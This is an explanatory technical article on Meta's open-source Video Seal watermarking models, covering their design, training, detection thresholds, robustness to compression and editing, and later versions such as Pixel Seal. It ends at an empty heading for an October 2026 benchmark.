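# Meta Video Seal: invisible watermarking for AI-generated video

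## What Video Seal is and what Meta released with it

Video Seal is a pair of small neural networks for marking video invisibly. The embedder hides a binary message in the pixels, and the extractor reads it back, ideally even after someone has compressed, cropped or otherwise edited the file. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, released both as open source on 12 December 2024. Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) describe the design and the tests in *Video Seal*.

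Video Seal is meant to help identify AI-generated video, which viewers find harder and harder to tell from camera footage. A label can be stored in a file's metadata, but platforms and editing programs often drop the metadata when they re-encode a clip. A visible logo survives re-encoding but distracts the viewer. Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) gives both drawbacks as reasons for putting an invisible signal in the pixels, with enough redundancy to survive re-encoding and edits.

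The same engineers also use invisible marks to work out which account posted a video first and which device recorded it (Ray-Ban Meta glasses are their example). A mark's meaning depends on who embedded it and what message they chose, so a mark alone is not evidence that AI made a video.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints

In this field, a watermark is a signal hidden in a file's pixels or sound that software can detect but people are not meant to notice. For instance, a company that runs a video generator might add the same faint pattern to every clip, and a social network might check each upload for it.

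C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata, defines a manifest, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. A manifest might record that a certain camera shot a clip on Tuesday and that an editor trimmed it on Thursday. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. A manifest holds far more detail than a watermark and is harder to fake, but if the metadata is lost, nothing in the picture replaces it.

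Fingerprinting software computes a short summary of how a video looks and stores it in a database, without changing the file. A broadcaster could fingerprint a news clip when publishing it and later recognise a re-uploaded copy by its similar summary. The method only works for videos that somebody registered beforehand.

These techniques can support one another. Soft binding uses a watermark or fingerprint to find a file's manifest after its metadata is lost. For example, the watermark might carry the number 48213, and an archive would store the manifest under that number. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) regard systems that combine signed metadata, fingerprints and watermarks as the most robust. Some AI companies already combine two of these. The French developer Mistral now adds a hidden watermark and signed C2PA metadata where the file format allows (Williams,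 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*). Marking is on by default in Mistral's Vibe app and off by default for developers who use its programming interface.

### Marking a finished video or marking during generation

Video Seal is a post-hoc method, which means it watermarks videos after they are made. It uses the same embedder for phone recordings, old films and the output of any generator.

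The alternative is to change the generator so that its output already carries the mark. Stable Signature, an earlier method listed on Meta's page for its watermarking tools, builds the mark into the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns its internal representation into pixels. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2025) first marked that internal representation, which was 20 times faster than marking the pixels, and then trained the generator itself to produce the mark (*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*).

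Post-hoc marking is the practical choice for someone who has to mark video from several sources, because one tool covers them all. But it is a separate step, so anyone running a freely downloadable generator can skip it, whereas a mark built into the generator's weights takes more work to remove.

### The numbers that describe a watermark

The payload is the binary message that a watermark carries. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 different messages, enough to number the versions of a model. The first Video Seal model's 96 bits can encode about 8 × 10²⁸, more than enough for a user to give every video its own number.

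Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the extractor reads correctly. If 84 of 96 bits are right, bit accuracy is 0.875. The extractor returns 96 bits for any video, watermarked or not. On an unwatermarked video, about half of those bits will match a given message by chance, so a bit accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This makes it necessary to decide how many matching bits count as a detection. Suppose an operator embeds the same message of *n* bits in every video and reports a mark whenever at least *t* bits match. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked videos that the detector wrongly reports as marked. If each bit read from an unmarked video is a fair and independent coin flip, the rate is

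$$\text{FPR} = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

With 96 bits and a threshold of 72, the false positive rate is about one in two million. Rates this low matter on large platforms. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day, where a false positive rate of one in a thousand would send a million clips to manual review daily. At one in two million, about 500 clips a day would need review.

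The coin-flip assumption may not hold. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that the bits a decoder reads from unmarked content are neither equally likely nor independent. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) lists as an advantage that the formula needs no rigorous calibration on unmarked files, but anyone who will accuse people based on a detection should also measure the false-positive rate on real unmarked video.

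A video watermark also has to survive codecs such as H.264 and H.265, which compress video by storing some frames in full, reconstructing others from them, and discarding detail that viewers will hardly notice. An invisible watermark is this kind of detail, so compression can remove it. A higher constant rate factor (CRF) means stronger compression, so the same clip saved with H.264 is smaller and lower in quality at CRF 40 than at CRF 20.

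Two scores describe how close the marked video stays to the original, and for both, higher is closer. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, comes from the average squared difference between pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE is that average and 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. If a typical pixel is off by 2.55 steps, PSNR is 40 decibels, roughly the level above which Petrov and colleagues call a watermark relatively imperceptible. VMAF, a score from Netflix, predicts how viewers would rate a video and takes motion into account. A mark that flickers from frame to frame may look harmless to PSNR, which compares one frame at a time, and still lower the VMAF score.

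### The release of 12 December 2024

Meta (2024) announced Video Seal alongside eight other research projects. It released the trained model weights, the paper, the code for training and running the model, and a web demo. It also released Omni Seal Bench, a leaderboard for comparing watermarking methods.

Meta described the licence only as permissive. The Decoder identified it at the time as the MIT licence in *Meta releases AI video watermarking model that survives common edits*, and the *VideoSeal* code repository (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2025) lists the same licence. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. A company can build Video Seal into a commercial product without asking or paying Meta. It can also use the training code to train its own model, for example with a different payload.

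The release also gave other researchers something to compare against. For lack of an established open video model, Fernandez and colleagues took five image watermarking models and adapted them to video:

| Image model | Payload |
|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 48 bits |
| MBRS | 256 bits |
| CIN | 30 bits |
| TrustMark | 100 bits |
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits |

The team had to train its own HiDDeN model because no public weights existed. The evaluation code runs baselines like HiDDeN through the same tests as Video Seal, but users have to download third-party weights separately because Meta does not own them.

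Meta released all this partly because other researchers could not check published results or compare methods fairly. Fernandez and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "none of the existing video watermarking models have been publicly released". The paper's abstract does mention "rare open tools and methods", so the claim is probably about trained neural models for video, not all open watermarking software. Most earlier models were also limited to small pictures, such as 128 × 128 pixels, or short clips of around 64 frames. Meta also wanted to get other developers to add watermarking when they build generative models.

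### Audio Seal and Watermark Anything

San Roman and colleagues published Audio Seal, which marks speech, in January 2024, almost a year before Video Seal. Its detector estimates the probability that a watermark is present in each audio sample. At 16,000 samples a second, this is precise enough to find a few seconds of cloned voice in a long genuine recording. The mark can also carry an optional 16-bit message, which doesn't affect detection. In tests, the message could be used to identify which of 1,000 models had produced a recording almost perfectly, even after edits. According to the package page for Meta's *AudioSeal*, the MIT licence has covered the weights as well as the code since 2 April 2024, and a version that can mark live streams was released on the same day as Video Seal. A script in the Video Seal repository marks both the picture and the sound of a video file.

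Sander and colleagues published Watermark Anything, a model for still images, in November 2024. It handles images that are only partly watermarked, such as a real photograph with an AI-generated face pasted in. An ordinary watermark becomes harder to detect as the marked area shrinks, and its extractor returns one result for the whole image. The Watermark Anything extractor classifies each pixel as marked or unmarked, then reads a separate 32-bit message from each marked region. It recovered these messages with less than one wrong bit on average from regions covering no more than a tenth of the image. Meta re-released the model under the MIT licence on 12 December 2024, with new weights trained on a subset of SA-1B, a large collection of photographs.

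### Later versions

The Video Seal repository now offers four models.

| Model | Released | Payload | Status or purpose in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | December 2024 | 96 bits | Legacy baseline |
| Video Seal 1.0 | March 2025 | 256 bits | Stable version |
| Chunky Seal | December 2025 | 1,024 bits | High capacity, larger model |
| Pixel Seal | December 2025 | 256 bits | Best robustness and invisibility |

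The first two versions share a name, which can mislead readers. Requesting "videoseal" from the *VideoSeal* repository returns version 1.0, but the results in the December 2024 paper are for the 96-bit model. Meta trained each embedder together with its own extractor, so anyone reading a watermark needs to know which version embedded it.

Chunky Seal, a scaled-up Video Seal for images, came out of theoretical work by Petrov and colleagues on how much data an image can hold. They retrained Video Seal on the easiest case they could devise, a single plain grey image with a limit on PSNR and no edits to survive, and it failed to hide even 1,024 bits. A method they built by hand for the same image hid 456,509 bits. They concluded that the networks and their training limit capacity, and that images can hold far more data than current models hide in them. Chunky Seal then reached 1,024 bits under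 normal conditions, with image quality and robustness similar to Video Seal's. It requires a larger model, and few users need a message that long.

Pixel Seal aims instead to make the watermark less visible. Measures such as mean squared error treat a change in a clear sky the same as a change in foliage, although people notice the change in the sky much sooner. Souček and colleagues report that models trained on such measures, including the original Video Seal, can leave visible blobs in flat areas. They dropped those measures from training and relied on a second network trained to distinguish marked images from originals, which pushes the embedder to leave no visible trace. Pixel Seal is trained on images but can also mark video without further training.

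Meta now presents these models as part of a family called Meta Seal, with open weights under the MIT licence. The family also covers text and training data, and it includes WMForger, an attack that forges watermarks to test how secure they are. The newest models listed in a copy of the Video Seal repository's front page date from December 2025, though Meta launched another invisible watermark, Content Seal, in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* that every picture from Meta's image generator, Muse Image, carries the Content Seal watermark.

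## How to mark a video and read the mark back

The 96-bit Video Seal model marks a frame by shrinking it, computing a faint distortion that encodes the payload, then enlarging the distortion and adding it to the original frame. To read the mark, a second network scores each bit of the payload in every frame, and the software averages the scores over the video. The mark resists compression and editing because of how Fernandez and colleagues trained the two networks together.

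### Embedding the payload

The software first shrinks each frame to 256 × 256 pixels, whatever its shape, because the embedder works only at that size. The embedder is a U-Net with 16 million parameters. A U-Net reduces a picture in steps to a small grid of features and then builds it back up, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the reducing steps to the rebuilding steps. In this embedder, the smallest grid, called the bottleneck, measures 32 × 32 and holds 128 numbers at each position.

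The network adds the message at its bottleneck. A learned table holds two vectors of 192 numbers for each of the message's 96 bits, one for a 0 and one for a 1. The software looks up the vector for each bit's value, averages the 96 vectors and attaches the result to every position in the grid. Each position then has 320 numbers that describe the picture and the message. The rest of the network uses these numbers to compute the distortion *w*, a small amount to add to or subtract from the colour values of each pixel.

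The software then enlarges *w* to the size of the original frame and adds it:

$$x_w = x + \alpha \cdot \text{resize}(w), \quad w = \text{Embedder}(\text{resize}(x), m)$$

Here *x* is the original frame, *m* the payload and *x_w* the marked frame. The full-size frame never passes through the network, so it keeps its detail, and the network does the same amount of work per frame at any resolution. On a 1920 × 1080 frame, each value in *w* covers about 7.5 × 4.2 pixels, so the mark is a fairly coarse pattern.

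The factor α sets the watermark's strength. Doubling it doubles every pixel change, which quadruples the mean squared error and lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels, but the mark survives more damage. Fernandez and colleagues set α to 2.0 for the 96-bit model. In the current *VideoSeal* repository, the setting is called `scaling_w` and defaults to 0.2. The two numbers belong to different models, so copying the paper's value into the newer software gives ten times the default strength.

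Running the embedder on every frame would be slow. The software therefore runs it on every fourth frame and copies the distortion to the next three, a method the paper calls temporal watermark propagation:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \text{Embedder}(x_i, m) & \text{if } i \bmod k = 0 \\ w_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *k* = 4, a 240-frame clip needs 60 runs. An older shortcut marked only every *k*-th frame, which left most of the frames the extractor reads unmarked and made the mark more vulnerable to compression.

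A larger *k* saves more time, and in tests on five-second clips it hardly affected how well the payload survived a combination of H.264 compression, a crop and a brightness change. But the distortion tends to follow the shapes in the frame it came from, so when something moves, the copies lag behind and can show up as shadows or flicker. At *k* = 4 and 24 frames a second, a copy is at most an eighth of a second old.

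The example code that Fernandez and colleagues published with the 96-bit model embeds a random payload and returns it with the marked video. The operator has to store that payload to compare it with later readings. For long videos, the repository has a streaming script that works clip by clip, even on a laptop, and writes the payload to a text file. The script that marks picture and sound together loads the whole video into memory, so it only suits short videos.

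### Reading the payload

The extractor has 24 million parameters and also works on frames of 256 × 256 pixels. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches (256 here) and relates each patch to all the others. A final stage averages over the patches and returns 96 scores per frame, one for each bit. A positive score means 1 and a negative score means 0.

The software averages each bit's scores over all the frames before it decides:

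$$\hat{m}_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_{i,j} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *s* is the score of bit *j* in frame *i* and *T* is the number of frames. Suppose three frames give a bit the scores −0.4, 1.1 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the software reads a 1, although the first frame alone would have given a 0.

Reading more frames raises accuracy but takes longer. Someone screening many uploads might read only the first few seconds of each, then the full video in doubtful cases. Fernandez and colleagues also tried three more elaborate ways of combining the scores. On combined edits, these raised bit accuracy from 0.730 to 0.742, too little to justify the added complexity.

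In the quick-start code in the *VideoSeal* repository, the still-image example runs the detector on the original picture instead of the marked copy. The detector returns a string of bits even for an unmarked picture, so it's worth checking that an adapted version recovers a known payload before relying on it.

### How the networks learn to survive edits

In each training step, the software embeds a random payload, edits the marked pictures at random and passes the result to the extractor. It then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the errors. Over many steps, the embedder comes to produce distortions that survive the edits, and the extractor gets better at reading what remains.

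The training edits include crops that keep at least 70% of each side, rotations of up to 10 degrees, perspective changes, mirror images, blur, colour changes, JPEG compression and H.264 compression at CRF 9 to 27. Video compressed more heavily than CRF 27 is outside the training range.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, or losses. The message loss is the cross-entropy between the payload and the extractor's output:

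$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[m_j \log p_j + (1-m_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

where *p* is the probability that the extractor assigns to a 1. It is small when the extractor gives high probability to the right bits and grows quickly when it is confidently wrong. The pixel loss is the mean squared difference between the marked and the original picture. For the discriminator loss, the team trained a third network, the discriminator, to tell marked pictures from originals, and penalised the embedder when it succeeded.

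These losses conflict, since training on the message loss alone would produce a glaring mark and training on the pixel loss alone would produce no mark. Fernandez and colleagues gave the message loss a weight of 1.0, the pixel loss 0.5 and the discriminator loss 0.1. They also rescaled each loss by the size of its effect on the embedder's last layer, so that a loss with large values would not dominate. They tried replacing the pixel loss with two more sophisticated measures of visual difference, but the gains did not justify the complexity.

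Codecs cause a further difficulty. To adjust the embedder, the software needs gradients, which describe how a small change in each pixel would affect the losses. It can compute them for a crop or a brightness change, but not for H.264. DVMark, an earlier video watermark, got round this with a neural network that imitates a codec. Fernandez and colleagues used the real codec and a trick called the straight-through estimator:

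$$x_{\text{edited}} = x_w + \text{nograd}\left(T(x_w) - x_w\right)$$

*T* is the codec, and "nograd" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass, the two *x_w* terms cancel, so the extractor receives compressed video. In the backward pass, the bracket contributes no gradient, so the embedder is updated as if the codec had left the picture unchanged. This is an approximation, since compression does change the picture, but it works well enough for training.

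The team first trained both networks on 500,000 photographs for 800 epochs (rounds). It then added 1.3-second video clips for a further 300 shorter epochs. Towards the end, it froze the embedder and trained only the extractor.

Fernandez and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by training more models with parts of the recipe changed. Models trained first on images and then on compressed video did best. Their accuracy rose quickly once the video training began, especially at CRF 40 and 50, and PSNR did not fall. Models trained only on video read very few bits correctly. The experiment used 16-bit models, which are easier to train, so it is better evidence for the order of the stages than for the size of the gain at 96 bits.

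A second experiment tested the final stage on models with 64 and 128 bits. After 1,000 epochs of joint training, another 200 epochs on the extractor alone improved bit accuracy, including under compression. Visibility did not change, because the frozen embedder kept producing the same marks. For the same reason, an operator could retrain an extractor against a new kind of edit and use it on videos already in circulation. Compression makes training slow and unstable, so the team also tried saving it for this last stage. This brought no significant benefit, and they recommend including all the edits from the start.

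### Speed

Fernandez and colleagues timed the 96-bit model on 20 clips of 10 to 24 seconds, with *k* = 4. The computer had two Intel Xeon 6230 processors, 480 GB of memory and, for the GPU runs, a Tesla V100 with 16 GB. The times exclude loading and saving the video.

| Time per second of video | GPU | CPU only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.42 s | 1.14 s |
| Extraction | 0.11 s | 0.69 s |

A one-minute clip therefore takes about 25 seconds to mark with the GPU and 68 seconds on that processor alone, which is slightly too slow for a live stream. A smaller network would not be much faster on the GPU. TrustMark's embedder needs a quarter of the arithmetic but takes the same 0.42 seconds, because most of the time is spent moving large frames between processor and GPU and handling them at full size.

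Meta had the same bottleneck in production. Its available GPUs could not encode video, so every frame had to go back to the CPU. Marking on the CPU alone took more than twice as long at first, but Meta's engineers tuned how the software divides the work and brought the total time to within 5% of the GPU version. They could then run several jobs at once on one machine without slowing any of them, and chose CPUs for the service.

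They also found that a watermark increases the bandwidth a video needs, because it adds detail that the codec has to store. Their first version needed around 20% more bandwidth for the same picture quality. They largely removed this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark.

### Deciding whether a video carries the mark

Fernandez and colleagues use a p-value to decide how many of the 96 bits must match. The p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would match at least as many bits of the payload as the extracted bits do. The false positive formula from the previous section gives this probability when *t* is set to the number of matches observed.

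Take a limit of one false positive in a million. The probability of exactly 72 matches out of 96 is

$$\binom{96}{72}\frac{1}{2^{96}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

The probability of 72 or more bits matching by chance is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is under the limit. For 71 or more, it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit. The threshold is therefore 72 correct bits, or 75%.

For a 256-bit payload, the same calculation gives 167 bits, or about 65%. A longer payload can tolerate a larger share of errors because the share of bits that match by chance stays closer to one half. For the same reason, bit accuracy alone is a poor way to compare models. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 0.9 on a 64-bit payload is roughly equivalent to 0.8 on a 128-bit one.

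These thresholds apply when the operator is looking for one known payload. A company that gives each customer a different payload, and wants to know whose video has leaked, has to compare the extracted bits with every payload it has issued. Each comparison is another opportunity for a chance match. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, give the false positive rate for a search through *N* payloads:

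$$\text{FPR}_N = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR})^N \approx N \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The approximation holds while the result is small. If the company has a million customers and keeps the threshold at 72 of 96 bits, about 38% of unmarked videos will match at least one of them. To keep the chance of a false match across the whole search below one in a million, the chance for each comparison has to stay below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).

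| Payload | Bits needed for one known payload | Bits needed when searching a million payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 96 bits | 72 (75%) | 82 (85%) |
| 256 bits | 167 (65%) | 184 (72%) |

The stricter threshold causes more marked videos to go unrecognised after heavy editing. The Stable Signature paper estimates that its 48-bit mark could identify the right user out of 100,000 for 98% of unedited images, but for only 40% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression combined. An operator who already suspects a particular source can avoid the stricter threshold by testing only that source's payload, provided the suspicion did not come from the search itself.

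These thresholds assume that bits read from unmarked content behave like independent, fair coin flips, which is not true of several watermarking models. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues found that their own extractor produced strongly biased and correlated bits from unmarked images, and they added a mathematical correction to remove both the bias and the correlation. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a worse case in WavMark, an audio watermark that reads 32 bits from each second of speech. Its decoder was heavily biased towards 0 on unmarked speech, so an operator whose payload was all zeros could not rely on the theoretical false positive rate.

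*WARP* (2026), a benchmark for image watermarks, is more reassuring. For TrustMark, it compared the formula with results from 100,000 unmarked images. A statistical test confirmed that the bits were not perfectly independent and fair, yet the detection rates from the two methods differed only slightly. But if the true false-positive rate were one in a million, a test of 100,000 images would have only about a 10% chance of producing a false positive, so the comparison can't confirm the formula at the thresholds discussed here.

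Choosing the payload at random is an easy precaution. It makes the formula exactly right when averaged over all possible payloads, however biased the extractor is, because each bit of a random payload independently has a 50% chance of matching any fixed bit. But a customer will still face repeated false accusations if their payload happens to resemble the bits that the extractor tends to return for, say, dark or blank footage. Only a test on real unmarked video will reveal this. The formula also doesn't account for someone deliberately copying a mark onto another video.

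The result can also depend on the computer. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that some watermark bits changed between x86 and ARM processors because the two convert colours slightly differently. A video that only just reaches the threshold on a server might miss it on a laptop, so anyone who may have to defend a result should record the hardware and software along with the number of matching bits.

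### What Pixel Seal changed

Pixel Seal keeps the basic procedure but uses a different training recipe and larger networks, with 43.8 million parameters in the embedder and 33.4 million in the extractor. Souček and colleagues wanted to get rid of the original model's blobs and make training reliable, since small changes to the loss weights could leave a model with a visible mark or no readable mark.

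With the pixel loss gone, only the message and discriminator losses remain. To control visibility, the team can exaggerate the mark in the pictures they show the discriminator. Exaggerating it by a factor of 2.5 makes flaws easier to catch, so the embedder learns to make a mark that is fainter but somewhat less robust. The released model uses a factor of 1, so the mark isn't exaggerated.

Training then runs in three stages. The first uses only the message loss, with α at 1.0, and the model learns to write a robust but visible mark. In the second, the team adds the discriminator and gradually lowers α to 0.2. The third fine-tunes the model at that strength. When the team started with α at 0.2 or with the discriminator on, the extractor never recovered more than 50% of the bits, which is no better than guessing.

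The third change concerns where the mark goes. The software computes a map of how much change each part of the picture can hide, high along edges and in texture, low in smooth areas, and multiplies the distortion by it:

$$x_w = x + \alpha \cdot \left(\text{resize}(w) \odot \text{JND}(x)\right)$$

JND stands for "just noticeable difference", and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Video Seal 1.0 already used a JND map. Pixel Seal computes the map at the picture's full resolution, because enlarging a low-resolution distortion can smear it from an edge into the smooth area next to it. Pixel Seal also applies the edits and the discriminator at higher resolution during training, so that the training pictures are closer to those the networks will process in use.

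Ablations by Souček and colleagues suggest that the map and the higher resolution improved Pixel Seal more than dropping the pixel loss did. Pixel Seal scored 0.44 on a visibility scale where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice a difference. The score rose to 1.34 without the map and to 0.96 without the discriminator. Training at a fixed 256 × 256 cut bit accuracy after combined edits from 0.94 to 0.68. Restoring a small pixel loss barely changed the results (visibility was 0.41), but with ten times that weight the model failed to learn a mark. The main advantage of leaving out the pixel loss therefore seems to be that there is one less setting that can ruin a training run.

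For video, Pixel Seal also replaces the copying of distortions. Its embedder averages coarse internal features over four neighbouring frames but computes the fine detail of the mark for each frame, so the mark can follow movement. In the team's test configuration, this was 1.7 times as fast as processing every frame separately, with practically the same accuracy and PSNR.

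## How well the mark survives compression and editing

Marks from the first Video Seal model hold up well under moderate compression, cropping and brightness changes. They fail under very heavy compression, 90-degree rotation or strong colour shifts. Marks from later versions survive cropping much better, but heavy compression combined with other edits still damages them. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's own tests, and the main independent comparison for video, from October 2026, used only six clips.

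You can test a mark by embedding a known payload in a set of videos, editing each copy, reading the payload back and counting the matching bits. It's best to use the edits the videos will really go through, such as a particular platform's upload settings, and to include unmarked videos to check for false alarms.

Researchers usually report the average bit accuracy together with log₁₀(p), where p is the p-value from the previous section. A value of −6 means that the probability of a match at least this good arising by chance is one in a million. More negative values are stronger evidence of a mark, whatever the payload length.

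### Results for the first model

Fernandez and colleagues tested the 96-bit model on SA-V, a collection of videos filmed in several countries. They marked the clips at full resolution, edited them and read the payload from the first three seconds. Bit accuracy was 0.99 on unedited clips.

| Edit (first model, 2024) | Bit accuracy | log₁₀(p) |
|---|---|---|
| H.264, CRF 30 | 0.97 | −24.3 |
| H.264, CRF 40 | 0.89 | −16.7 |
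| H.264, CRF 50 | 0.72 | −6.6 |
| H.265, CRF 50 | 0.54 | −1.0 |
| Crop to half the area | 0.97 | −24.0 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.49 | −0.3 |
| Hue shift of 0.25 | 0.61 | −2.5 |
| H.264 at CRF 30, crop to half, half brightness | 0.89 | −16.6 |
| H.264 at CRF 40, crop to half, half brightness | 0.72 | −6.1 |
| H.264 at CRF 50, crop to half, half brightness | 0.58 | −1.6 |

The mark holds up fairly well under H.264 compression at CRF 40, although training only included compression up to CRF 27. CRF 50 is close to the strongest setting H.264 encoders normally allow, and few people would publish a video at that quality. H.265 does more damage at higher settings, with bit accuracy falling from 0.96 at CRF 30 to 0.76 at CRF 40.

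Some of the damage may come from how codecs handle colour. H.264 files usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. With a variant of H.264 that stores full red, green and blue values, bit accuracy at CRF 50 was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the usual format. This is only weak evidence, because the same CRF may not mean the same loss of quality in both variants. The team suggests embedding the mark in a colour format better suited to codecs.

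Only larger rotations are a problem. The mark survived a 10° rotation with a bit accuracy of 0.94, and mirroring the video had almost no effect. If a video has been turned by 90°, the operator can turn it back before reading the mark. Trying all four orientations of every video makes a chance match up to four times as likely, so the threshold must be slightly stricter.

The hue result is more surprising, because the training included shifts of this size. A shift of 0.25 is a quarter turn of the colour wheel, which turns red objects yellow-green. On still photographs, the model read 98% of the bits correctly after a shift of 0.1 and about 85% after 0.2, but did no better than chance after 0.3.

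Combining edits damages the mark more than any one of them does alone. Compression at CRF 30 and a crop to half the area each left bit accuracy at 0.97, and darkening left it at 0.99, but all three together lowered it to 0.89. Testing one edit at a time will therefore make a mark look more robust than it is on social media, where people often crop and filter a clip before the platform compresses it.

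### Why averages can mislead

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Fernandez and colleagues write that the combined edit at CRF 30 gives an average log₁₀(p) of −6.1. They conclude that a detector would recognise most of these videos at a false positive rate below one in a million. But their full results list −6.1 at CRF 40 and −16.6 at CRF 30.

The full results are consistent with the bit accuracies. An accuracy of 0.89 means about 85 of 96 bits are correct, which would happen by chance only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. So −6.1 is the value for CRF 40, and the evidence at CRF 30 is much stronger than the text suggests.

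At CRF 40, however, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an average of −6.1 doesn't show that most videos pass a threshold of −6. Suppose the extractor reads 90 of 96 bits correctly from one video and 57 from each of three others:

| Video | Correct bits | log₁₀(p) | Passes at −6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | −19.9 | Yes |
| B, C and D | 57 each | −1.4 each | No |
| Average | 65 | −6.0 | |

The average is at the threshold, but three of the four videos fail. One very clear reading can outweigh several poor ones because log₁₀(p) falls steeply as the number of correct bits rises. The real results at CRF 40 are similar. The average bit accuracy of 0.72 is about 69 bits, below the 72 needed to pass, but the average log₁₀(p) is just past −6.

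To find out how many videos a detector will catch, an operator should measure the share that pass at the threshold they plan to use. The videos that fail are also worth examining because they may have something in common, such as dark scenes or fast motion.

### Where other methods did better

Watermark Anything survived tight crops better than Video Seal. When a crop kept only 30% of the picture, Watermark Anything still recovered practically every bit, while Video Seal's bit accuracy fell to 0.80. But Watermark Anything has only 32 bits, so even a perfect reading is limited evidence, and the average log₁₀(p) was almost the same for both (−9.5 for Watermark Anything and −9.7 for Video Seal). On photographs cropped to a tenth of their area, Watermark Anything recovered 79% of its bits and Video Seal did no better than chance.

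Several methods did better on compression alone. TrustMark makes for the fairest comparison because its 100-bit payload is about as long as Video Seal's.

| Edit | TrustMark bit accuracy | Video Seal bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| H.264, CRF 40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| H.265, CRF 40 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Hue shift of 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Crop to half the area | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| H.264 at CRF 30, crop to half, half brightness | 0.52 | 0.89 |

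An archive that only re-encodes its files might therefore have preferred TrustMark to the first Video Seal model, but Video Seal was clearly the better choice for videos that people will crop.

These results use each method's default strength, and some methods leave more visible marks than others. Fernandez and colleagues therefore varied the strength and compared the methods at equal VMAF. TrustMark and MBRS still gave stronger evidence on simple edits over much of the range. Video Seal did better on the combined edit, especially when the marks were faint.

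### How visible the mark is

On five-second SA-V clips, the first model scored a PSNR of 48.0 decibels and a VMAF of 93.8 out of 100. Its PSNR was the highest of the six methods tested, and only MBRS had a higher VMAF, at 94.1.

These scores understate how visible the mark is. Fernandez and colleagues warn that even at very high scores, the artefacts "may be annoying to the human eye", depending on the video. The model's blobs tend not to follow moving objects, while TrustMark's pattern can track the motion and look like a shadow. The team adds that there is still no clear way to measure such flaws in video.

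PSNR misses the blobs because it averages the error over the whole picture. Changing 1% of the pixels by 20 brightness steps gives the same PSNR, about 42 decibels, as changing every pixel by 2 steps. The first change could be an obvious spot in a clear sky, and the second would be hard to see anywhere.

Souček and colleagues later confirmed the problem on 1,000 AI-generated images. They scored visibility on the scale they used to test Pixel Seal's training, where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice. The scale is based on an internal Meta study.

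| Model | PSNR (higher is closer) | Visibility score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 | 1.07 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 48.7 | 0.45 |
| Pixel Seal | 48.9 | 0.34 |
| TrustMark-P | 49.0 | 0.19 |

Of these four, the first model had the best PSNR but by far the worst visibility score. TrustMark-P, a version of TrustMark made to be less visible, had the best visibility score but was much less robust than Pixel Seal. The test covered only still images, so it can't show whether a mark flickers in video. Before choosing a watermark strength, an operator should watch some marked videos at full size, including shots with plain walls or sky.

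### How the newer versions compare

Souček and colleagues also compared the three models on 121 clips from Movie Gen, Meta's video generator. The table gives bit accuracy, with log₁₀(p) in brackets. Geometric edits include crops and rotations.

| Model | Compression | Geometric edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 (96 bits) | 0.86 (−16.7) | 0.82 (−14.4) | 0.70 (−6.9) |
| Video Seal 1.0 (256 bits) | 0.89 (−51.5) | 0.88 (−50.0) | 0.63 (−12.1) |
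| Pixel Seal (256 bits) | 0.86 (−48.6) | 0.97 (−68.0) | 0.70 (−25.6) |

Video Seal 1.0 is slightly better than Pixel Seal on compression alone, but Pixel Seal is much better on geometric and combined edits. Results on 96 camera-shot SA-V videos were similar. Pixel Seal is therefore the better default for video that people will edit, and Video Seal 1.0 is a reasonable choice for video that will only be compressed.

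On combined edits, Video Seal 1.0 read a smaller share of its bits correctly than the first model, but its longer payload meant the result was still stronger evidence of a watermark. Its average accuracy was 63%, just below the 65% needed for a 256-bit payload, so a detector will probably miss many of the most heavily edited clips.

Souček and colleagues ran their own tests and didn't report scores from Omni Seal Bench, Meta's leaderboard. The October 2026 benchmark also leaves Omni Seal Bench out of its review of earlier benchmarks. For current models, the published tests are a better guide than the leaderboard.

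### The independent benchmark of October 2026

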